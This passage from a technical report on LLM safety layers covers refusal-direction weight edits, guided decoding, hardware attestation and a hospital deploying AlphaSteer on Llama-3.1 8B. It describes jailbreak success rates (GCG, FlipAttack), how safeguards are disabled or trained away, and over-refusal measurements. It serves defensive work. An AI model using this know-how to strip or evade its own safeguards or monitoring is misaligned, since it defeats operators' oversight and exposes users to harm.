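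Chhabra and colleagues wrote the refusal direction r into the weights instead of adding it while the model runs. In the simple form that they used to compare directions, each chosen weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

If the old matrix gave the output h, the new one gives h + α(r · h)r. This enlarges the part of the output that lies along r. In the earlier two-number example, with r = (5, 0) and α = 0.01, the output (3, −1) becomes (3.75, −1), and (8, −1) becomes (10, −1). An output that pointed away from refusal would move further away. The full method, SPECTRA, restricts the change to the directions most active on harmful requests, which should reduce the effect on harmless ones. Ordinary software applies the change automatically because it is part of the weights.

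GCG's success rate on the medical model fell from 31% to 4% with the direction from the original chat model, but only to 25% with the direction computed from the medical model itself. This is one comparison on one model, but it suggests that an operator who fine-tunes a model should keep the original as a source of safety components.

### The case for safeguards that are easy to remove

The framework gives three reasons to release add-on safeguards with an open model even though anyone can disable them: the safeguards help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give downstream developers something to build on. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which makes the same three points without experiments to support them. The post's ratings of different techniques are also its researchers'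 best guesses, so the two documents together provide only one expert judgement.

The argument about downstream developers has the best support. The refusal direction from the original Llama 2 protected the medical version better than the medical version's own direction did, and one shared SafeDecoding expert protected three related models. A developer who publishes such components saves every later operator the work of making them. Later corrections help less, because they don't protect operators who never install them.

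A separate safety layer could plausibly prevent accidents too, since harmless fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving the layer in place. But the experiments measure only responses to deliberately harmful requests, not accidents in everyday use. A careless operator would also benefit only if the layer were on by default, so the developer would have to build it into the software that most people use.

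Deterrence is the weakest of the three arguments. Ordinary users don't need to remove a safeguard if they can download an already stripped copy. A default layer may put off people who don't know such copies exist or don't bother to look for them. How many people that is remains unmeasured. (Pupils using a school's server are in a different position, since they can't reach the layer at all.)

### Training a model on its own guided answers

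An operator can also use guidance to produce training data and then stop using it. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, tried this with a model trained on preferences, that is, on pairs of answers of which one was better. At each step, their program compares the model's predictions with those it made before the preference training:

A(v) = log [p_after(v) / p_before(v)]

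It picks the token v with the highest A among tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one.

Suppose preference training lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.50 and raised that of "I" from 0.30 to 0.40. Greedy decoding would still pick "Sure". Guided decoding would pick "I", because its ratio of new to old probability is 1.33, compared with 0.83 for "Sure". A nonsense token that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 100, but guided decoding would exclude it because its probability is still below the limit of 0.05.

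This guidance requires two model runs per token. To eliminate the extra run, Berdoz and colleagues started with a model trained on only 10% of a preference dataset. They had it write one answer to each prompt with guidance and one without, then trained it on these pairs with the guided answer marked as the better one. After a second round, the model's score under ordinary decoding came close to that of a model trained on the full dataset.

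The score came from a reward model that rates answers by general human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether resistance to jailbreaks would carry over. Across six datasets, the guidance itself improved answers least on HH-RLHF, which Einbinder and colleagues also used to test safety. Guided answers beat ordinary ones in 60 to 63% of comparisons there, against 66 to 99% on the other five.

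An operator could apply the same method to a safety layer, using guided refusals as the better answers. The refusals would then be trained into the weights and have the same weaknesses as any other refusal training. Someone with the weights could train them away with little compute, and the operator could erode them by accident in the next round of fine-tuning. It therefore makes sense to do this training last, after fine-tuning the model for its task.

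### Hardware that attests which software is running

Patients, parents or regulators may want evidence that an operator uses the safety layer it advertises. Special hardware can provide some through a procedure called remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which code is loaded into a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that even the operating system can't read or alter. The processor computes a short fingerprint of that code and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved code.

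*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies it to a safety program that runs alongside an AI agent. The signed statement covers the program, the user's input and the response, so any user can check that the safety program ran when the agent produced that response.

For decoding-time guidance, the fingerprint would have to cover the weights, the steering vector and all the settings as well as the program, because an operator could run the approved code with different weights or with the guidance strength set to zero. Even then, it would show only what ran. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", so someone would still have to test whether the approved layer works.

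The basic technology is available now. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates the feasibility of controls on running AI models, calls attested inference a "near-term" option. Google and Amazon rent out suitable machines, but their main services for running AI models don't offer attestation to customers. *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement within two to three years.

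*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how to run a safety benchmark and answer users' prompts inside protected hardware. *AttestLLM* (2025) checks models with billions of weights on people's own devices. It tests a few randomly chosen layers at intervals and blocks the model if they have changed. This check covers only the weights, so a separate guidance program would need its own.

None of this stops someone with an ordinary copy of the weights from running them on another machine. Preventing that would require releasing the weights only in encrypted form, with hardware that decrypts them for approved software. According to the framework, nobody has demonstrated such methods at the scale of the largest models.

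### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer staff questions and has chosen Llama-3.1 8B. Newer models are available, but this one has published results for several guidance methods. The hospital should fine-tune the chat version and then measure how often the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

The hospital's staff will ask about overdoses, poisons and self-harm, so avoiding over-refusal is the main constraint. SafeDecoding is the easiest layer to install and adds little to the time per token, but it made Llama 2 refuse many more harmless requests. AlphaSteer is a better fit because it stopped most jailbreaks on Llama-3.1 8B and hardly changed how many safe XSTest questions the model answered. However, the model refused about a quarter of harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones, which is too many for a hospital. The hospital should therefore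 add a few thousand real staff questions, with patient details removed, to the roughly 14,000 harmless prompts AlphaSteer needs. Kwon and colleagues found that the triggers of selective steering methods can be unstable across subjects, so the published scores are only a rough guide to how AlphaSteer would handle medical questions.

AlphaSteer adds little computation. Each activation holds 4,096 numbers, so applying AlphaSteer's matrix at one layer takes about 34 million operations per token, while the model needs about 16 billion. That adds 0.2% per steered layer, or less than 7% even if the program steers all 32 layers. The staff time needed to collect the questions and run the tests will be a greater burden.

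The hospital should run these tests on the complete system before staff use it:

- **Jailbreaks at several strengths.** A slightly lower strength cost AlphaSteer nearly all its protection against FlipAttack.
- **Real questions kept out of the training data.** If the model wrongly refuses none of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%.
- **Medical accuracy with and without the layer.** Steering has damaged abilities that its developers didn't test.
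- **A check at every restart.** The hospital keeps one harmful request that the model answers without guidance and refuses with it. If the model answers, the layer isn't running. This would catch a software update that silently drops it.

After any further fine-tuning, the hospital has to recompute the matrix and repeat the tests.

Some jailbreaks will still work. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time, and an attacker limited to three would succeed about 19% of the time. Hospital staff log in under their own names, so the hospital can limit attempts by suspending an account after a few refused requests. An administrator could still switch the layer off. Attestation would help if an outside company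 ran the system and the hospital wanted proof that the layer was on.

The layer also doesn't prevent factual errors. If a doctor asks for a dose and the model gives the wrong one, the request is harmless and the answer looks harmless, so neither would trigger AlphaSteer. The hospital needs clinicians to check the model's medical answers, whichever safety layer it installs.
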